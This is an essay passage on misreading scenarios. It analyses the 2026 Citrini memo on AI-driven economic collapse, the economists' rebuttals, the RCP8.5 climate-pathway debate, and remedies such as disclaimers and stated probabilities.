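- **A new security tool.** The AI company Anthropic had released a tool that finds security flaws in software. Shares in the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike fell 9.8 per cent.
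- **Company news and weather.** Novo Nordisk's US-traded shares fell 16.4 per cent after a disappointing drug trial, and airline shares fell after a snowstorm.

IBM's shares fell 13 per cent, their largest one-day fall since 2000. *Stock Market Update*, from the investor site Briefing.com, attributes this to news that Anthropic's Claude could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old programming language. The Dow gives more weight to companies with higher share prices, so IBM's fall of $33.78 a share took roughly 200 points off the index, about a quarter of its total fall that day. Briefing.com reports that investment firms were already under pressure because one of them, Blue Owl, had restricted withdrawals the week before.

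The timing doesn't clearly show that the memo caused the fall either. The memo had circulated since Sunday, yet the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose, as Sosnick noted that day in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (2026). AI fears had also caused a bigger fall on 12 February, before the memo existed. The S&P 500 lost 1.6 per cent that day as investors sold companies that AI might harm, according to Fortune's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026).

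The larger losses at companies named in the memo are the best evidence that it had an effect. But Citrini chose companies that looked exposed to AI, and those might have fallen anyway on a day when investors were worried about AI. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines price movements around 24 February and finds the sharpest falls among firms whose revenue depends most on slow software modernisation. The study is exploratory and covers few companies, but its result fits Anthropic's product news at least as well as it fits a panic over the memo. The memo probably contributed to the fall, but nobody can determine how much. The $700 billion is the market's whole loss that day, so it doesn't measure the memo's effect.

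A fall in prices also doesn't prove that investors mistook the scenario for a forecast. If Citrini's scenario would lower the S&P 500 by 27 per cent, an investor who raised its probability by four percentage points would value the index about 1 per cent lower. That investor could still think the scenario very unlikely. The adjustment may not have been justified, since the memo contained arguments but no new facts.

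### What economists objected to

Krugman argued in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that Citrini had left out the people who would gain. If AI makes companies much more productive, he reasoned, prices fall and customers spend the money they save elsewhere. He could think of no case in which technological disruption of an industry had caused an economic crisis. Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, said the memo "violates some of the basic accounting in economics", according to PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*.

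Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities wrote the most detailed rebuttal, which Lichtenberg summarises. Flight pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were 11 per cent higher than a year earlier and that daily use of generative AI at work was stable. He also argued that the feedback loop would slow, because replacing office workers on such a scale would take far more computing power, and its price would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. The newsletter writer thezvi agreed in *Citrini's Scenario Is A Great But Deeply Flawed Thought Experiment* that there was too little computing power, and found it unrealistic that the government in the story does nothing.

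These objections differ in strength. Job advertisements from early 2026 can show that a collapse hasn't begun, but not that it won't happen by 2028. Krugman himself allows that AI could cause a recession if the people and firms it hurt had large debts and had to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He saw no evidence for this, but it is close to what happens in Citrini's story, where mortgages and company loans go bad. The two sides therefore disagree partly about who owes how much, which a central bank can investigate now.

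The memo's defenders pointed to the "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. That precedent supports the idea that workers may not share in the gains from new technology, but it gives much less support to the memo's scenario of 10.2 per cent unemployment within about two years.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models a similar collapse in demand. In its simulations, rapid adoption of AI can cause a crisis, but fast and large enough redistribution by the government can offset the fall in demand completely. The paper also sets out what would count substantially against its scenario by 2028:

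1. Wages in the occupations most exposed to AI grow at least as fast as the average.
2. New kinds of jobs that complement AI appear at least as quickly as new jobs did after earlier waves of automation.
3. AI lowers prices by more than it lowers pay, so the median household is better off.
4. Loan defaults don't rise in the sectors most exposed to AI.

A finance ministry could track these four signs and prepare a redistribution scheme in case they go the wrong way.

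### What followed the memo

The market rebounded the next day. Lawler reports in *Software stocks just gave investors a masterclass* that within six months of the software sell-off, the Nasdaq was back at record highs and many software shares had more than recovered. The recovery doesn't refute a story about 2028, but investors who sold that Monday because of the memo may have lost money.

The memo reached policymakers. Besides Yared, Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller responded within two days, saying it overstated the effect on jobs, according to MishTalk's *Fed's Lisa Cook Warns Fed Might Not Be Able to Counter AI*. Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) reports that Shah called for a tax on windfall gains from AI to cushion job losses. None of these reactions gave a government a new plan or power. The memo may have helped individual investors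 who checked what their savings depended on, but nobody has measured that.

Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* describes prediction markets where people can now also bet on the scenario. It counts as having happened if at least three of five conditions hold before July 2028. Two of the conditions are unemployment above 10 per cent and a fall of more than 30 per cent in the S&P 500. An ordinary financial crisis could meet both, so the odds don't measure how likely AI is to cause the collapse.

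*Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Citrini sells a newsletter for $999 a year. Shah is an investment manager. Both stand to gain from wide attention. Their assumptions are more extreme than those of most economists who replied. Self-interest could explain this, but so could their stated aim of exploring a neglected danger. None of this shows that they profited from the fall.

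*If everything is an AI crisis, then nothing is*, a column in Singapore's Business Times, complained that the "scenario" label let Citrini make improbable claims without having to defend them. That criticism is fair for the causal claims, such as the claim that nothing would slow the crisis, which a writer should defend in any scenario. It is less fair for the unemployment figure of 10.2 per cent, which Citrini never claimed was likely.

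### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

In climate research, experts have misread scenarios in the same way, and for longer. In 2011, researchers published four pathways for the greenhouse gases in the atmosphere so that climate modellers could all use the same inputs. In the highest, RCP8.5, the gases and other human influences trap an extra 8.5 watts of heat per square metre by 2100. The developers assigned no probabilities and said that the pathways were not forecasts. RCP8.5 was at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy.

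Many studies called RCP8.5, a climate scenario with strong warming, "business as usual". The phrase can mean either that governments adopt no new climate policy or that current trends continue. RCP8.5 was one of many possible scenarios of the first kind, but readers easily took it for the second. Modellers had a good technical reason to use it, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in the weather. A study of crop failures could choose RCP8.5 for that reason, and a newspaper could then report the result as what would happen unless governments acted.

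Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters challenged the practice of presenting RCP8.5, a worst-case emissions pathway, as the likely outcome in their January 2020 *Nature* comment, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. They argued that RCP8.5 generally required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, and that existing policies pointed to about 3 °C of warming, well below the nearly 5 °C often associated with the pathway. They feared that this practice would make people see the problem as unsolvable. They wanted researchers to label RCP8.5 an unlikely worst case and to use more plausible pathways beside it.

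Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the pathway later that year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO₂ emissions*. They calculated that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 per cent of RCP8.5, and considered it the best match to mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match relied on uncertain estimates of land-use emissions, and that the pathway's fossil fuel emissions were too high. In the letter to *Nature* on robust methods, other critics objected to basing planning on probabilities, which revived the dispute of 2001.

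People disagree partly because they care about different dates. A pathway can be close to actual emissions until 2050 and still require an implausible amount of coal in 2090. An engineer designing a drain to last 25 years and a government planning sea defences for 2100 could reasonably judge RCP8.5 differently. Severe warming could also follow from lower emissions if the climate is more sensitive than expected, so a high pathway can be useful in a stress test even when its assumptions about coal use are wrong.

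The IPCC's 2021 report took a middle position. It said recent developments in energy made such high emissions unlikely, but it assigned no probabilities to its scenarios. A newer set of seven scenarios was designed for the seventh round of the international comparison of climate models. Its designers judged that the emissions in RCP8.5's successor had become implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. Their new High scenario has lower emissions, but the seven scenarios still have no probabilities.

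This correction is sensible, but leaving out the old high end is also a judgement about likelihood. One of the new names, "Medium", could encourage another misreading.

### The missing worlds and the middle one

Peter Schwartz warned in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) against sets of three scenarios, because people tend to treat the middle one as the most likely and use it as a forecast. Suppose a labour ministry publishes scenarios in which AI eliminates 1, 3 or 20 per cent of jobs. A minister who budgets for 3 per cent is treating that figure as a forecast, although nobody at the ministry predicted it. If the three scenarios were equally likely, the average loss would be 8 per cent.

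A set of scenarios can also steer attention by what it leaves out. None of the five futures in the British government's 2023 set is largely benign, so a journalist who reads about them may conclude that a good future isn't possible. The public workshops on that set don't show whether it had this effect, because participants were already more concerned than excited about AI.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, make a broader claim, that competing stories about AI risk narrow the choices governments consider. They compare three texts:

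| Group | Text | Future | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worried about extinction | *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Superintelligent AI wipes out humanity | Halt or strictly control development worldwide |
| Accelerationists | *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen | Technology brings abundance | Remove obstacles to growth |
| Critical AI scholars | *Research Philosophy*, by the Distributed AI Research Institute | Technology serves marginalised communities | Refuse harmful systems |

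A government that listened only to the first group might neglect discrimination by the welfare software it already uses, while one that listened only to the third might have no plan for an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Oldenburg and Papyshev recommend a more pragmatic approach that treats none of these futures as inevitable.

Their evidence shows that the stories favour different policies, but not that the stories restricted any government's choices. They examined one manifesto from each group, and no scenarios or government decisions. They also write that all three groups present the course of AI as predetermined, but they find that one of them, the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks people can reshape or reject the technology.

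Two studies they cite deal more directly with government. Bareis and Katzenbach found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable and disruptive, which supports the claim that debate has narrowed. Bakiner studied 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act and found many conflicting views of AI, so EU lawmakers did hear alternatives. A stronger test would be to list the policies a ministry was discussing before and after an influential scenario appeared, and compare them with those discussed in a ministry that ignored it.

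### Scenarios that change the future they describe

Sarma and colleagues describe how forecasts can influence what they predict. Optimistic forecasts of AI attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Their main example is Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about progress in computer chips. The semiconductor industry based its technology plans on it, and companies believed they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues think such a shared expectation can also be useful, for instance to coordinate safety research.

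Their argument concerns forecasts, but a scenario can have the same effect if people act on it. Critics of stories such as *AI 2027* worry that an AI race between the United States and China becomes likelier when each government reads that the other will race. A simple model with invented scores shows how this could happen. Each government can race or hold back, and its score depends on what its rival does:

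| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | −10 |
| Race | 3 | −4 |

Suppose two rival governments are each deciding whether to race or hold back. Each scores 6 if both hold back and −4 if both race. If only one races, it scores 3 and the other scores −10. Let p be the probability a government gives to its rival racing. Its expected score is 6(1 − p) − 10p = 6 − 16p if it holds back and 3(1 − p) − 4p = 3 − 7p if it races, so racing is better when p is above 1/3. If a gripping story raises p from 0.25 to 0.40 in both capitals, both governments switch from holding back to racing, and each scores −4 instead of 6.

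People who write such warnings reply that their stories also show why racing is dangerous. Suppose the story convinces both governments that a country that races may lose control of its AI, which lowers both scores for racing by 4. Racing is then better only when p is above about 0.78, so at 0.40 both hold back. If a rival's loss of control would do the same damage to a country that held back, the score for holding back while the rival races falls from −10 to −14. The threshold then drops to about 0.54, which is still above 0.40.

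The effect of a story about an AI race depends on whether it changes readers' beliefs about the rival more than their beliefs about the danger. Nobody has measured which changes more among officials. Writers can still influence this, for example by giving the rival government believable reasons to hold back and describing how each side could check the other's compliance.

RCP8.5 shows why it is hard to prove that a warning averted what it described. The pathway now looks implausible partly because of climate policy, which projections of severe warming helped to justify. But governments had many climate studies to draw on, and solar panels also became cheaper because of industrial subsidies and larger factories. It would be wrong to credit RCP8.5 with the lower emissions, or to call it a failed forecast because of them.

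The Citrini memo is less likely to have changed the future it described. A lasting fall in software shares could have made it harder for software companies to refinance their loans, which would have made the memo's wave of defaults more likely. The recovery in share prices makes that unlikely.

### Which remedies work

Disclaimers are the most common remedy, but the evidence suggests they do little. Krugman compares the memo to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which alarmed some listeners despite notices during the broadcast that it was a drama. The laboratory studies of imagined events and of stories labelled as fiction also suggest that disclaimers have little effect, though none tested one on an AI scenario. Researchers could do so cheaply by showing the memo to two groups, one with the label and one without, and asking both how likely the outcome is.

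A disclaimer in the preface is also lost when somebody quotes a figure. Writers could put the condition in the same sentence as the figure: "If AI replaces office workers this quickly and the government does nothing, unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent." A journalist could still cut the condition, but would have to do so deliberately.

Researchers have tested the use of several scenarios together more thoroughly, with mixed results. Comparing scenarios helped freight planners move towards flexible plans, but seeing best and worst cases made students' sales forecasts less accurate. Adding scenarios can reduce the risk of leaving out something important if they differ in ways that matter. It does little to prevent misreading if journalists report only the most alarming one, which is likely.

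Stating a scenario's probability is the most direct way to address misreading. If Citrini had given its scenario a 3 per cent chance, a headline announcing the crash would have been plainly wrong. The experiments on judgement didn't test whether published probabilities stop the public from misreading a scenario, and a made-up figure would give false precision. Writers who have no basis for a figure can instead state which conditions would have to hold and what evidence would count against the scenario, as *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* does.

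Using an even number of scenarios leaves no single middle one for readers to settle on, but this seems to be a rule of thumb that nobody has tested properly. With four scenarios on one scale, such as the OECD's, a reader can still settle between the middle two. Naming scenarios after their causes, rather than calling them "high", "medium" and "low", may do more to prevent this.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure of interests in an experiment outside scenario work (*The Dirt on Coming Clean*, 2005). They asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose that incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

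Scenario writers should disclose who paid them, what they sell and which investments would gain from the story, because critics and regulators need to know. But readers shouldn't have to correct for the bias themselves. A ministry that wants to use a scenario from an interested party could ask someone without that interest to rewrite its main assumptions, then check whether the recommended policy is still the best choice.
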